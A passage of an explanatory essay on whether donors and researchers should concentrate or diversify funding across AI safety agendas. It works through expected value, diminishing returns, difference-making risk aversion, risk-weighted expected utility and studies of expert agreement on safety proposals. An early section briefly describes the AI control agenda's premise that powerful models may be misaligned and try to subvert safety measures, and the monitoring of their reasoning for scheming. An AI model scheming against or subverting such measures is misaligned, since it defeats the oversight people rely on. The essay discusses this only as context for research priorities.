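# Difference-making risk aversion and whether altruists should diversify AI safety bets

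## The choice between one safety agenda and several

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. People in the field disagree about what form the harm will take and what would prevent it, so their work divides into agendas, which are lines of research that each rest on their own assumptions about these questions. Donors, foundations and researchers (all called "givers" below) have limited money or time, and must choose whether to put all of it into the agenda that looks best or spread it over several. Difference-making risk aversion bears on this choice. It is a preference for being fairly sure of doing some good oneself over taking a gamble that would do more good on average.

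The choice is hard because one false assumption can make an agenda fail even when the people working on it do everything right. In its annual review of technical AI safety, Arb Research lays out the reasoning for how each agenda is supposed to help. The most heavily staffed agenda adjusts a model's outputs until they match what people want. Its assumptions include that progress is generally smooth and that a model will find it hard to deceive its trainers without practice. Another agenda, AI control, starts from nearly the opposite premise, that early powerful systems are misaligned and actively trying to subvert safety measures, and that researchers need protocols to get useful work out of them anyway. Monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of scheming depends on that reasoning accurately recording how the model reached its answer.

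Backing the wrong agenda may do harm as well as waste money. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that realistic interventions can promote alignment under one conception of it and be counterproductive under another, partly because the conceptions are based on different views of the threat.

General advice to donors is divided on whether to diversify. *Most donors get risk wrong*, by a donation adviser, recommends that donors diversify their grants and take more risk within the portfolio. The EA Forum wiki entry *Philanthropic diversification*, from the effective altruism community (people who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources), cites a 1997 article by Steven Landsburg for the view that a donor should pick a single charity. Funders of AI safety have not settled the matter either. *Open questions in AI safety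 grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists unresolved questions for a strategy summit that October.

### Expected value and diminishing returns

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by probability. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, gives the example of a trip to the beach. The trip is worth 2 if the weather is cold (probability 0.2), 3 if it is warm (0.4) and 6 if it is hot (0.4), so its expected value is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4. A giver who ranks options by expected value alone is risk-neutral.

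A donor deciding where to give needs to know how much good the next unit of money will do, which economists call its marginal value. This can differ greatly from the average good done per unit so far. *Thinking at the Margin*, an introductory article, gives the example of GiveWell, which recommends charities according to how much good additional donations would do.

Returns are constant when each further unit does as much good as the one before it, and diminishing when it does less. According to the EA Forum entry, a donor who gives a very large amount, or gives to a very small charity, will run into diminishing returns. Buchak adds the case of an all-or-nothing project. Because it either succeeds or fails, money can only raise its chance of success, and each extra sum may raise that chance by less than the last.

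Diminishing returns can justify splitting money between agendas even if the giver is not risk averse. Suppose the first unit of money given to one agenda does 10 units of good and the second does 6, while the first unit given to another agenda does 9. A giver with two units of money does 19 units of good by splitting them and 16 by putting both into the first agenda.

### Risk aversion

Most people would rather have 100 dollars for sure than an even chance of 50 or 150 dollars, though both average 100. Economists call the gamble a mean-preserving spread of the sure sum because it moves probability from the middle towards both extremes without changing the average. In a smaller spread, taken from Buchak, a sure 4 becomes a gamble with a 0.8 chance of 4 and a 0.1 chance each of 3 and 5. Someone is risk-averse about a quantity if they dislike every mean-preserving spread in it.

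Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, represents this attitude by scoring each amount on a scale that rises more slowly as the amount grows. If the score is the square root of the amount, the sure 100 dollars scores 10, while the gamble scores 7.07 or 12.25, which averages 9.66, so the person prefers the sure sum. This person would accept as little as 93.30 dollars for certain in place of the gamble, since the square root of 93.30 is also 9.66, and so would give up as much as 6.70 dollars of expected value to avoid the spread. Buchak defends a theory called risk-weighted expected utility, in which a person can also be risk-averse by giving extra weight to the worse results.

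### Two agendas, two units of money

The numbers in this example are invented. A giver has 2 units of money. Agenda A does 10 units of good per unit of money if the danger it targets is real, and Agenda B does 9 if its own danger is real. An agenda does no good if its danger is not real, and returns do not diminish. Each danger independently has a 0.5 probability of being real, so there are four equally likely states.

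| Option | Both dangers real | Only A's danger real | Only B's danger real | Neither real | Expected value | Chance of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| All on B | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 50% |
| Even split | 19 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9.5 | 25% |

Splitting evenly lowers expected value by half a unit compared with backing A alone, but it halves the chance of doing no good. It also lowers the chance of a very good result, from a 50% chance of doing 20 units of good to a 25% chance of doing 19.

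If B were exactly as good as A, the split would yield 20, 10, 10 or 0. Backing A alone would then be a mean-preserving spread of the split, so every risk-averse giver would prefer to split. Because B is slightly worse, the choice depends on how risk-averse the giver is. A giver who scores results by their square root would still split, because the split has an average score of 2.63, compared with 2.24 for A alone.

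The choice between one safety agenda and several resembles a case in *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022). A donor, Mustafa, has 1,000 dollars to give to a charity that distributes bednets against malaria, a charity that treats children for parasitic worms, or both. He thinks the bednets are slightly better in expectation, but he gives each charity a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. If he backs one, he runs a 50% risk that his money achieves nothing, and if he splits it, the risk may fall to 25%. Greaves and colleagues report anecdotally that many people in his position do split their money and give this risk as their reason.

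### Two things to be cautious about

The explanation is incomplete until the giver specifies what is at risk. Every figure in the table above measures the difference made, which is how much better the world is if the giver acts than if the giver does nothing. How good the world turns out to be is a separate quantity, and it depends mostly on things the giver does not control. The background is how good the world would be, in each possible state, if the giver did nothing. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on decision theory, includes a "Null Option" among a person's choices, which amounts to accepting the background.

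The distinction has no practical effect if the background is the same in every state. Suppose the world would contain 100 units of good whatever happened. Backing A alone would then lead to a world worth 120 or 100, and the split to a world worth 119, 110, 109 or 100. The value of the world varies as much as the difference made, so a giver will be equally averse to both kinds of variation, provided the aversion does not weaken as the world gets better.

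They differ when the background varies. For example, a danger might have a 0.5 probability of being real. Without the giver's help, the world is worth 0 if the danger is real and 10 if it is not. The giver can fund a steady project that adds 5 units of good in either case, or a targeted project that adds 10 if the danger is real and nothing otherwise.

| | Danger real | Danger not real | Average |
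|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Difference made by the steady project | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Difference made by the targeted project | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| World with the steady project | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| World with the targeted project | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A risk-neutral giver is indifferent between the projects because they do equal good on average. A giver who is averse to risk in the difference they make chooses the steady project, which is certain to do 5 units of good. A giver who is averse to risk in how good the world is chooses the targeted project, because it brings the world to 10 in both states. The two risk-averse givers make opposite choices even though they agree on every probability and value.

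Greaves and colleagues call the steady giver's attitude difference-making risk aversion. The other attitude is risk aversion about the world. Buchak describes a similar pair of vitamin charities. One charity's vitamins work against a disease that may be present, and the other's improve the lives of healthy people. Money for the first charity works as insurance, because it does good only if the disease is present, when things would otherwise go badly. Safety agendas are often like the first charity, because research on a particular danger helps only if the danger is real, and the world's prospects are worse if it is.

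### What counts as doing nothing

Risk aversion about the world requires only a view of how good each possible outcome would be. Difference-making risk aversion also requires specifying what would happen if the giver did nothing, because the difference made is measured against that baseline.

The difference someone makes is the gap between the outcome if they act and the outcome if they don't, regardless of who brings either about. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a drowning child, where there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is the better placed of two passers-by, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the rescuer. She saves the child, but the outcome is no better than if she had done nothing, and probably worse. A foundation that pays for a safety project another funder was about to support is in much the same position. The difference it makes comes from what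 the other funder does with the money this frees up, rather than from the project's results.

For a donor with cash in hand, the baseline seems easy to fix. Greaves, in a talk also titled *On the desire to make a difference*, describes doing nothing as keeping the dollars in the bank or spending them on very expensive coffee. A researcher's baseline is harder to define, because someone who turns down a safety job will take another job that also has effects. The baseline also isn't always inaction in the ordinary sense. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, points out that a person with recurring donations already set up will keep giving unless they step in, so any change of plan becomes the act to be measured.

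The choice of baseline can change how the options rank. If the giver choosing between agendas A and B has a standing order that sends both units of money to B, and that order is the baseline, then leaving it alone makes a difference of 0 in every state. Moving everything to A makes a difference of +2 if both dangers are real, +20 if only A's is, −18 if only B's is and 0 if neither is. The average is +1, but the spread is wide. Moving to an even split gives +1, +10, −9 or 0, with an average of +0.5. A giver who is averse enough to risk in the difference made will therefore leave everything with B, the option with the lowest expected value. With money in the bank as the baseline, the same giver would have split. Treating the standing order as the baseline changes none of the outcomes, so it has no effect on a giver who is averse only to risk in how the world turns out.

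St Jules objects that someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to give inaction this special status, and proposes other baselines, such as an option picked at random from those available. Greaves and colleagues grant the "do nothing" baseline for the sake of argument. They add that if no coherent version of it exists, or if it cannot bear moral weight, that alone counts against any preference that depends on it.

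### The positions

A risk-neutral giver facing the A/B example puts both units of money on agenda A, because that has the highest expected value. Buchak holds that a giver who is cautious about how good the world will be can have good reason to spread, depending on what the background is like. A giver who wants to be surer of having made a difference splits the money, because that cuts the chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%. Greaves and colleagues reply that this wish can conflict with benevolence, since it sometimes favours an option that another stochastically dominates, meaning that the other offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a better chance of reaching some. One could also argue that attitudes to risk do not matter when the stake is a single catastrophe, because the options then differ only in the probability of avoiding it. Other arguments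 for spreading do not require risk aversion and depend instead on how quickly returns diminish. The example also assumes that the two dangers are independent, but real agendas may share assumptions and fail together.

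## The case for backing only the best agenda

In the two-unit example, agenda A beats an even split by 10 to 9.5. There is also a general argument that almost any small giver who cares only about results should back a single agenda, whatever the exact figures. The economist Steven Landsburg popularised it in the online magazine Slate. In *Giving your all*, Landsburg (1997) asked readers to imagine a donor who plans to give first to CARE, an aid agency, and then to the American Cancer Society. If the donor heard that someone else was giving to CARE too, few people would think this a reason to skip CARE and give to the cancer society instead. But if CARE is still the best choice after a stranger's gift, it should still be the best choice after the donor's own, so the donor's next cheque should also go to CARE.

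The thought experiment works because a dollar does as much good coming from the donor as from a stranger. An AI safety donor can try the same test. If she would keep funding AI control after hearing that another funder had just given it $10,000, then having given it $10,000 herself is no reason to stop.

### The proof

Two informal proofs make this case mathematically. *The one charity theorem*, a post on a personal website, covers any number of charities. *A Mathematical Explanation of Why Charity Donations Shouldn’t Be Diversified* uses the example of a choice between a charity that saves antelopes and one that saves babies. Both proofs also apply to safety agendas.

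Let G be the total good in the world, which depends on how much money each agenda receives from everyone. The proof assumes that G is a smooth function of these amounts, with no jumps or kinks. A giver divides a sum T, giving a share s to agenda A and the rest, 1 − s, to agenda B.

Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. If T is small, each agenda therefore has a roughly constant slope, which is the marginal value of money there at its current level of funding. Call A's slope a and B's slope b. The gift then adds about

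T × (s × a + (1 − s) × b) = T × (b + s × (a − b))

units of good. The giver controls only s. If a is larger than b, the total rises steadily with s, so the best choice is s = 1 and A gets everything. If b is larger, the best choice is s = 0. More agendas make no difference to the reasoning. The good that a split gift does per unit of money is a weighted average of the slopes, and an average can't be higher than the largest number in it.

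In the example, a unit of money given to A does 10 units of good with probability 0.5, so A's slope, its expected good per unit of money, is 5. B's slope is 4.5. With a gift of T = 2, the expected good is 9 + s, where s is A's share of the gift. That is 10 if A gets everything and 9.5 for an even split. Each tenth of the gift moved from A to B lowers the expected good by 0.1 units.

When the slopes are equal, s drops out of the formula, so any split does as much good on average as backing either agenda alone. Exact ties should be rare.

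The proof still holds when the giver is unsure which agenda is best, because the slopes are already averages over the giver's uncertainty. Suppose a giver thinks A is 60% likely to be the better agenda. If it is, a unit of money does 6 units of good in A and 4 in B, and if not, it does 4 in A and 6 in B. A's slope is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, and B's is 4.8. Putting all the money in A does 5.2 units of good per unit of money on average, compared with 5.04 for the 60/40 split that many people would be tempted to choose to match the odds.

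The conclusion holds even when one option might be worthless. One reader of *A Mathematical Explanation of Why Charity Donations Shouldn’t Be Diversified* asked about a charity that reliably buys one year of healthy life per dollar and another with an even chance of buying three years or none. The second buys 1.5 years per dollar on average, so by the proof it should get all the money.

A small change in the giver's estimates can therefore move the entire gift. If new evidence lowers A's slope from 4.51 to 4.49 while B's stays at 4.5, everything goes to B. Although this switch looks erratic, choosing the wrong agenda near the switching point does little harm, because the two are almost equally good there.

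### Why the comparison with investing fails

Financial advisers tell savers to diversify, and people often apply the same advice to giving. *Charitable Diversity* (2007), a blog post, quotes Landsburg's argument against doing so. Someone who wants some high-tech stocks in a portfolio can make "a serious dent" in that problem by buying Microsoft shares and then move on to something else, as can someone who wants some exercise and plays two hours of golf. One donor's cheque makes no such dent in world hunger, so the donor has no similar reason to move on to another cause.

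Risk gives a second reason. Money is worth less to a saver the more of it she has, since she buys food with the first thousand dollars and holidays with the last. Losing half her pension would therefore hurt her more than gaining the same amount would help. If the figures for agendas A and B were thousands of dollars of yearly retirement income, she would be right to split, because the square-root scale used earlier is a reasonable rough model of how much one person benefits from income.

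Lives saved don't lose value in this way. The twentieth person a vaccine saves has as much to lose as the first, so saving 20 people is twice as good as saving 10. Nothing about the people justifies the square root. A giver could still be cautious on their behalf, as Buchak allows. But Snowden's *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019) argues that risk aversion is inappropriate in choices about other people's welfare.

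The comparison with saving also uses the wrong portfolio. In the discussion under the antelope proof, one reader pointed out that the equivalent of a saver's holdings is the total of everyone's donations. Someone who manages 0.1% of a 10-million-dollar fund that is already 90% government bonds has no reason to buy more bonds for balance. Similarly, a donor who thinks the safety field as a whole should cover several agendas should find out what other funders already support and give where the total falls furthest short, which is usually one agenda.

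### What the proof assumes

The case for backing only the best agenda requires the gift to be small compared with what that agenda already receives. Suppose an agenda has 50 million dollars and its slope, the good done by an extra dollar, falls in inverse proportion to its funding. A gift of 10,000 dollars lowers the slope by 0.02%, so splitting the gift could do more good only if the second-best agenda's slope were within 0.02% of the best's. A gift of 10 million dollars lowers it by 17%, which could easily make another agenda the better use of the last few million. This is why Snowden thinks the most persuasive reasons to split apply to large grant-making institutions rather than typical individual donors.

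The same giver can be small relative to one agenda and large relative to another. A researcher's working time is a tiny addition to an agenda with hundreds of staff but a big addition to one with three. A single grant can also fill a small project's budget. *The one charity theorem* suggests that even then the result may hold for whole classes of charities. A donor who has fully funded one control project can give the rest to another control project, and needn't switch agendas until a different one has more to offer than control as a whole.

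Many small donors can also have the same effect as one large donor. If a thousand donors follow the same recommendation in the same week, a dollar from the last does less expected good than a dollar from the first. Each donor can reason correctly but rely on outdated funding figures.

Smoothness fails if money only helps once it reaches a threshold. Suppose two projects each need exactly 5,000 dollars to go ahead. A donor with 10,000 dollars should fund both, because a second 5,000 dollars to either would do nothing. But this requires the donor to know where the threshold is and how much others will give. Suppose instead that a project needs 100,000 dollars, and other donors' total is equally likely to be anywhere between 50,000 and 150,000. A gift of 1,000 dollars then raises the chance of success by one percentage point, and a gift of 2,000 dollars raises it by two. Because the donor is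 uncertain about other gifts, the chance of success rises in proportion to the donation, even though the project has a sharp threshold.

Agendas may also help or hinder each other. In the discussion of *On Charities and Linear Utility*, one participant gave the example of polio vaccination, where outbreaks of vaccine-derived virus tend to occur in places with low coverage. Another replied that joint effects so rarely justify splitting an individual's donations that individuals can ignore them. The reply is mathematically sound for small gifts. If control research is worth more when other agendas do well, its marginal value already reflects the money those agendas have. Comparing marginal values leaves out only the interaction between the two halves of the giver's own gift, which is proportional to the product of two small sums.

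The proof does not assume risk neutrality. A giver who puts less weight on improvements to an already good world can build that weighting into G, as long as G stays smooth. This weighting may change which agenda has the steepest slope, but a small gift still goes to one agenda.

The proof does require the giver to care about the results and not about her own part in them. Another reader of the antelope proof argued that people who want to be confident that they themselves bought some good should diversify, while people who only want the good to exist should not. A gift of 10,000 dollars is a tiny part of the world's total good, so a linear approximation works. But the gift is all of the difference the giver makes, so any risk aversion about that difference applies fully to the gift.

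The argument also assumes that the amount given is fixed. *On giving to charity*, a reply to Landsburg, objects that nobody the writer knows budgets this way. Donors might give more if they can support several causes. The split does 4.75 units of good per unit of money and A does 5, so a donor who gives 5.3% more when splitting does as much good as one who gives only to A. This objection is serious for people whose giving depends on their enthusiasm, but weaker for a foundation with an annual budget or a researcher with fixed working hours.

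People also disagree about how diversification affects incentives. If donors give everything to the charity that scores best, charities have a strong reason to fake whatever the donors measure. Spreading the money makes faking less profitable, but it also makes real improvement less profitable. If donors ignored quality and gave equally to every charity, people would set up tiny charities just to collect a share. Safety funders who rely on written proposals should take the risk of faking seriously, but better evaluation addresses it more directly than splitting the money does.

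### Whether givers can rank agendas

This advice is only useful if the giver can tell where her money would do the most good. The best evidence on how well people judge safety research comes from Baig, Joren and Benton (2026). Their test, *TASTE*, measures whether AI models can pick the better of two research proposals, and to build it they first had to find out how often human experts agree.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each group of three proposals, first alone and then in pairs that discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

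Before discussion, the experts agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, but agreement stayed close to chance when confidence was weak or medium. When Baig and colleagues also required the two scores to differ by at least two points, agreement rose to 83%, though on fewer than 20 comparisons.

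The finished test has 92 pairs that passed these filters, and the estimated agreement among experts on them is 77%. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the models tested in August 2026, matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as chance. A donor who relied on one of those models to choose between two safety proposals would have done little better than choosing at random.

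Experts can agree and still be wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, point out that TASTE uses expert preferences as its standard, not research outcomes. In their own test, a model or a human expert designs a series of machine-learning experiments and gets a score at the end. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to check and give quick feedback, but nobody has a comparable score for whether an agenda will prevent a catastrophe.

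Choosing between agendas is probably harder than choosing between the proposals in TASTE, which were modelled on four-month projects in three areas of safety research. Even with these short projects, 23% of the disagreements in the discussions came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Agendas differ in these same assumptions. However, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, so a foundation that studies an agenda for weeks may do better.

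Expert judgement is also noisy elsewhere in AI research, especially when the options are close. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience judged each pair of proposals. All three agreed on only 5–12% of pairs when a trained model's proposals were compared with ones derived from published papers, and on 27–32% when the comparison was with weaker proposals from a model without that training.

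### What a noisy ranking does to the argument

Suppose a giver with two units of money correctly picks the better of agendas A and B with probability p. Giving both units to the better agenda does 10 units of good on average and giving both to the worse one does 9, so giving both to whichever looks better does 9 + p. An even split does 9.5 regardless of p. The table uses some of TASTE's percentages for p as an illustration.

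| Chance of picking the better agenda | Back the one that looks best | Even split | Gain from concentrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.50 | 9.50 | 0 |
| 53% | 9.53 | 9.50 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 9.60 | 9.50 | 0.10 |
| 77% | 9.77 | 9.50 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 9.50 | 0.50 |

If a giver has probability p of picking the better of two agendas, backing only their pick beats an even split by (p − 0.5) × d in expectation, where d is the difference in value between backing the better agenda and backing the worse one. Noisier judgement shrinks this gain, but the split is better in expectation only if the giver's judgement is worse than chance. At p = 53%, the gain is only 0.03d, so almost any other reason to diversify would outweigh it.

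The gain also depends on how much the agendas differ. If backing the worse agenda did 2 units of good instead of 9, d would be 8, and a giver who was right 77% of the time would gain 2.16 units by concentrating. The TASTE results give some reason to think that large differences are easier to see, since the experts agreed more often when one of them had scored the proposals far apart. Mistakes would then be most common when the agendas differ little and choosing the worse one loses the least good.

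Noise in the estimates can also change which agenda should get the money. Suppose a typical agenda does 5 units of good per unit of money, and a giver estimates 10 for a speculative agenda and 9 for a well-studied one. If she gives the first estimate half weight and the typical figure the other half, she should lower it to 7.5. If she gives the second estimate nine-tenths weight, it falls only to 8.6. The well-studied agenda now has the higher estimate, so it gets all the money.

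A giver who can't tell good agendas from bad ones has more to gain from learning to tell them apart than from splitting her money between them. She could pay for a careful evaluation, or wait. *The one charity theorem* treats future charities as further options, so saving the money can be the best choice for someone who expects to know more later. In AI safety, however, the danger may arrive before the better information.

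## The case for spreading out of caution about the world

The case for backing only the best agenda assumes that a giver should weight every possible result by its probability. Buchak disagrees. She thinks a giver who cares only about how good the world turns out to be can reasonably give extra weight to the worse possibilities, and often has good reason to split their giving between agendas. But this caution can also favor putting everything into one agenda, depending on what the world would be like without the gift.

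### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's theory starts from another way of calculating expected value. The trip to the beach described earlier is worth 2, 3 or 6, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. It is certain to be worth at least 2, has a 0.8 chance of being worth at least 1 more, and has a 0.4 chance of being worth another 3 on top of that. Its expected value is therefore 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4, the same as before.

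Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) changes one step in this calculation. It multiplies each improvement by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If the possible values from worst to best are u₁, u₂, … uₙ, then

REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(P(at least uₙ)) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected value. A common choice for a cautious person is r(p) = p², which gives a 0.8 chance a weight of 0.64 and a 0.4 chance a weight of 0.16. The beach trip is then worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12. Buchak calls people whose r curves upwards like this risk-avoidant.

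When r(p) = p², the REU of a gamble is the average result of playing it twice and keeping the worse result. This is because the chance that two independent plays both reach some level is the square of the chance that one does.

Buchak defends this freedom in a lecture at Oxford, transcribed by the Global Priorities Institute (2019). She argues that the value and likelihood of each outcome do not settle how much a person should care about avoiding bad results compared with keeping a chance of very good ones. She calls these concerns prudence and venturesomeness, and thinks people can reasonably balance them in different ways, within limits. For example, never crossing a street for fear of cars shows too little venturesomeness, while jumping out of an aeroplane with a homemade parachute shows too little prudence.

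### Splitting on a flat background

Suppose the background is flat, meaning that without the gift the world would be equally good in every state. In the two-unit example, putting everything on agenda A gives a 0.5 chance of doing 20 units of good, which is worth 0.25 × 20 = 5 to a giver with r(p) = p². An even split does 0, 9, 10 or 19 units, each with probability 0.25. The chances of doing at least 9, 10 and 19 are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the split is worth

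0.5625 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.0625 × 9 = 5.875.

The cautious giver splits her money between A and B, even though splitting has the lower expected value. She would do so as long as a unit of money did more than two-thirds as much good in B as in A when their dangers are real.

Her reason to split also depends on how the two dangers are related. The table gives the risk-weighted values for three cases. In all three, each danger still has a 0.5 probability of being real.

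| | Dangers independent | Exactly one danger real | Both real or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Even split | 5.875 | 9.25 | 4.75 |

If exactly one danger is real, the split is certain to do at least 9 units of good. If the dangers always come together, the split does good in the same cases as backing A, but slightly less of it.

This result is consistent with the proof that small gifts should go to a single agenda, because the proof assumes that the total good is a smooth function of the money each agenda gets. Risk-weighted value has a kink wherever two states are equally good, since a small change there alters which one counts as worse. On a flat background, all the states are equally good before the gift, so even a tiny gift can be worth splitting.

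Buchak's kind of caution also still favors splitting in some cases where scoring results by their square root no longer does. Suppose the world would contain 100 units of good whatever happened. A giver who uses square roots now prefers to back A alone, with an average score of 10.48 against 10.46 for the split, because 20 units make little difference to a world that already has 100. In Buchak's theory the extra 100 adds the same amount to every option, so the cautious giver still splits.

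### What hedging reveals about a giver

Cautious givers split their donations, but splitting shows that a giver is cautious only under certain conditions, which He, Liu and Wang (2026) work out in *Diversification Preferences and Risk Attitudes*. They distinguish weak risk aversion, which means preferring to receive a gamble's average for certain over taking the gamble, from strong risk aversion, which means disliking any change that spreads out a gamble's outcomes while keeping the average the same. The two are equivalent in expected utility theory but not in Buchak's theory. When utility is linear, a person in her theory is weakly risk-averse if r(p) is never above p, but strongly risk-averse only if r is also convex.

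He and colleagues then asked what follows if someone is always at least as happy with a mixture of two equally attractive gambles as with either one alone. The answer depends on how the gambles are related:

- If the gambles rise and fall together, a taste for mixing them implies nothing. It is compatible even with loving risk.
- If they have the same distribution and move in opposite directions, it implies weak risk aversion.
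- If they are independent and have the same distribution, it implies weak risk aversion, but only under a stronger assumption about how smoothly the person's preferences change.
- If they are interchangeable, so that swapping them leaves every joint probability the same, it implies strong risk aversion, and strong risk aversion implies it in return.

The proof for gambles that move in opposite directions starts by mixing any gamble equally with its mirror image, which does best when the gamble does worst. The mixture has the same average as the gamble and at most half its range. Repeating this step with each new mixture shrinks the range towards zero. A person who likes each mixture at least as much as the gamble it was made from must therefore like getting the average for certain at least as much as the original gamble.

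The independent case is weaker because someone who judges a gamble only by its best possible result loves risk but never objects to mixing two equally good independent gambles, since the mix has the same best result. A single decision to split between two independent agendas therefore proves little about the giver's attitude to risk, since the theorems concern preferences over every pair of a given kind.

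A giver may also split for reasons unrelated to risk. Buchak reported finding no sources confirming that people diversify their giving, but an experiment by Null provides some evidence that they do. In it, 200 real donors divided a gift between a charity they already supported and several international development charities. Most gave to more than one development charity even when the matching funds on offer were unequal, which meant giving up matching money worth 25% of their gifts. About two-thirds of the donors who split did so for the personal satisfaction of giving, while the rest appeared to be averse to risk in the social benefit.

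### Insurance against a bad background

If the danger an agenda targets would make the world worse, the background depends on whether that danger is real. Suppose the world without the gift is worth 70 if A's danger is real and 100 if it is not, and B's danger doesn't affect the background. The table shows the world's value in each state and its risk-weighted value with r(p) = p².

| Option | Both dangers real | Only A's real | Only B's real | Neither real | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
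|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 70 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 77.5 |
| All on A | 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 92.5 |
| Even split | 89 | 80 | 109 | 100 | 94.5 | 88.4 |
| All on B | 88 | 70 | 118 | 100 | 94 | 84.3 |

The cautious giver now funds only A, and prefers it to B by a much wider margin than a risk-neutral giver would. Money for A works as insurance, like the vitamins taken to prevent disease in Buchak's example. Money for B does half its good in states where A's danger is absent and the world is already in good shape.

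In this example, the states where A's danger is real are the worst ones however the giver divides the money, so the weights on the states are fixed. Each unit of money adds 7.5 to the risk-weighted value if it goes to A and about 3.4 if it goes to B. Because the weights are fixed, the one-agenda proof applies. Caution changes how much a unit adds in each agenda, but it gives the giver no reason to split the money between them.

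Safety agendas usually insure against different dangers, so it is more realistic to assume that B's danger also harms the world. Suppose each danger takes 30 units off a world otherwise worth 100. Splitting is then worth 71.75, backing A 71.25 and backing B 70, so the cautious giver still narrowly prefers to split. If A's danger instead takes off 40 units, backing A is worth 65 and splitting 64.4, so she backs only A. The case for spreading out of caution about the world therefore depends on the dangers being about equally bad. A giver who thinks one danger is clearly the worst should usually insure against it first.

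### What other givers have already done

Other people's gifts are also part of the background. Suppose the background is otherwise flat and other givers have already put 2 units into A and nothing into B. If a new giver adds 2 units to A, the combined result is worth 10 in risk-weighted terms. Splitting the units evenly raises this to 10.875, and putting both into B raises it to 11.75. The cautious giver should therefore give everything to B, even though it has the lower expected value, because this brings the field's total to 2 units in each agenda.

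Buchak distinguishes two ways to think about giving. A giver who sees it as an individual enterprise treats what others do as fixed and asks what to add. A giver who sees it as a collective enterprise asks how everyone's money together should be divided. In the lecture she said that effective altruists should diversify as a group but need not do so individually. Individuals have reason to diversify if they have no idea what others are giving. The practical advice for a cautious donor to AI safety is close to that for the risk-neutral donor in the last section, though the cautious donor will accept a somewhat less promising agenda to fill a gap in the field's total funding.

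### A wide background

Caution about the world matters less when the world is very uncertain for other reasons. The philosopher Christian Tarsney proved in *Exceeding Expectations* that enough background uncertainty can make the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant. That option is then the better choice under every risk attitude that Buchak's theory allows.

Tarsney's example is a gamble that saves two lives with probability 0.5 and costs one life with probability 0.5. Taken alone, it does not dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing has a better chance of avoiding a loss. This can change if the giver is also unsure of the background, meaning how much good the world contains apart from the gamble. For any target level of total good, success lifts the world over the target if the background was less than two lives short. Failure drops the world below the target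 if the background was at the target or less than one life above it. Success therefore helps over a range of backgrounds twice as wide as the range where failure hurts. If the background's probability is spread so evenly that it changes by less than a factor of two over any range of three lives, success is more likely to help than failure is to hurt. This is true for every target, so the gamble dominates doing nothing.

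Under the general theorem, the option with the higher expected value dominates once the background is wide enough, provided the background's extreme values become rarer no faster than exponentially. The width needed can be modest. In Tarsney's example, the background has a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its middle value, and a gamble costs one life with probability 0.5 and saves two with probability p. The gamble has a higher expected value than doing nothing if p is above 0.25, and it dominates if p is above about 0.2523.

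By the same calculation, backing agenda A alone dominates an even split between A and B once the 95% range of a background of the same shape reaches about 163 units either side of the middle. That is roughly eight times the most good the gift can do. Tarsney thinks anyone who cares about the total value in the world should be far more uncertain than that, so a small giver who is cautious about the world would have to act like a risk-neutral giver.

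Two conditions limit how far this applies to AI safety. Tarsney assumes that the background is independent of how the chosen option turns out, but A's danger affects both the background and the good that A does. A giver can deal with this by counting the harm from A's danger as part of each option's result. The remaining uncertainty must then be wide compared with that harm, which may be enormous.

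The other limit concerns small probabilities. If background uncertainty has a 95% range of 500 lives either side, a gamble must have at least a 0.6% chance of paying off to dominate saving one life for certain, however many lives it might save. Wider background uncertainty lowers this threshold roughly in proportion, but never to zero. A donor whose gift changes the chance of catastrophe by a billionth may therefore still be free to act on her caution.

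Buchak accepts that a dispersed background can remove the reason to split, but gives two replies. A giver who focuses on a particular cause or place faces a less dispersed background than one who looks at the whole world. And everyone's combined giving may be large enough relative to the background that a cautious group should still diversify.

### Probabilities nobody can pin down

All these calculations assume exact probabilities. Nobody has reliable figures for how likely a given AI danger is, and ambiguity aversion is a preference for options whose probabilities are better known. Buchak models it with a rule called α-maximin. The giver lists all the probabilities she thinks plausible, works out each option's expected value under each, and then combines the lowest and the highest:

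value = α × lowest expected value + (1 − α) × highest expected value.

She is ambiguity-averse if α is above 0.5. In the formula above, as in Greaves and colleagues, α is the weight on the lowest value. Buchak uses α for the weight on the highest value, so her example with α = 0.25 has α = 0.75 here.

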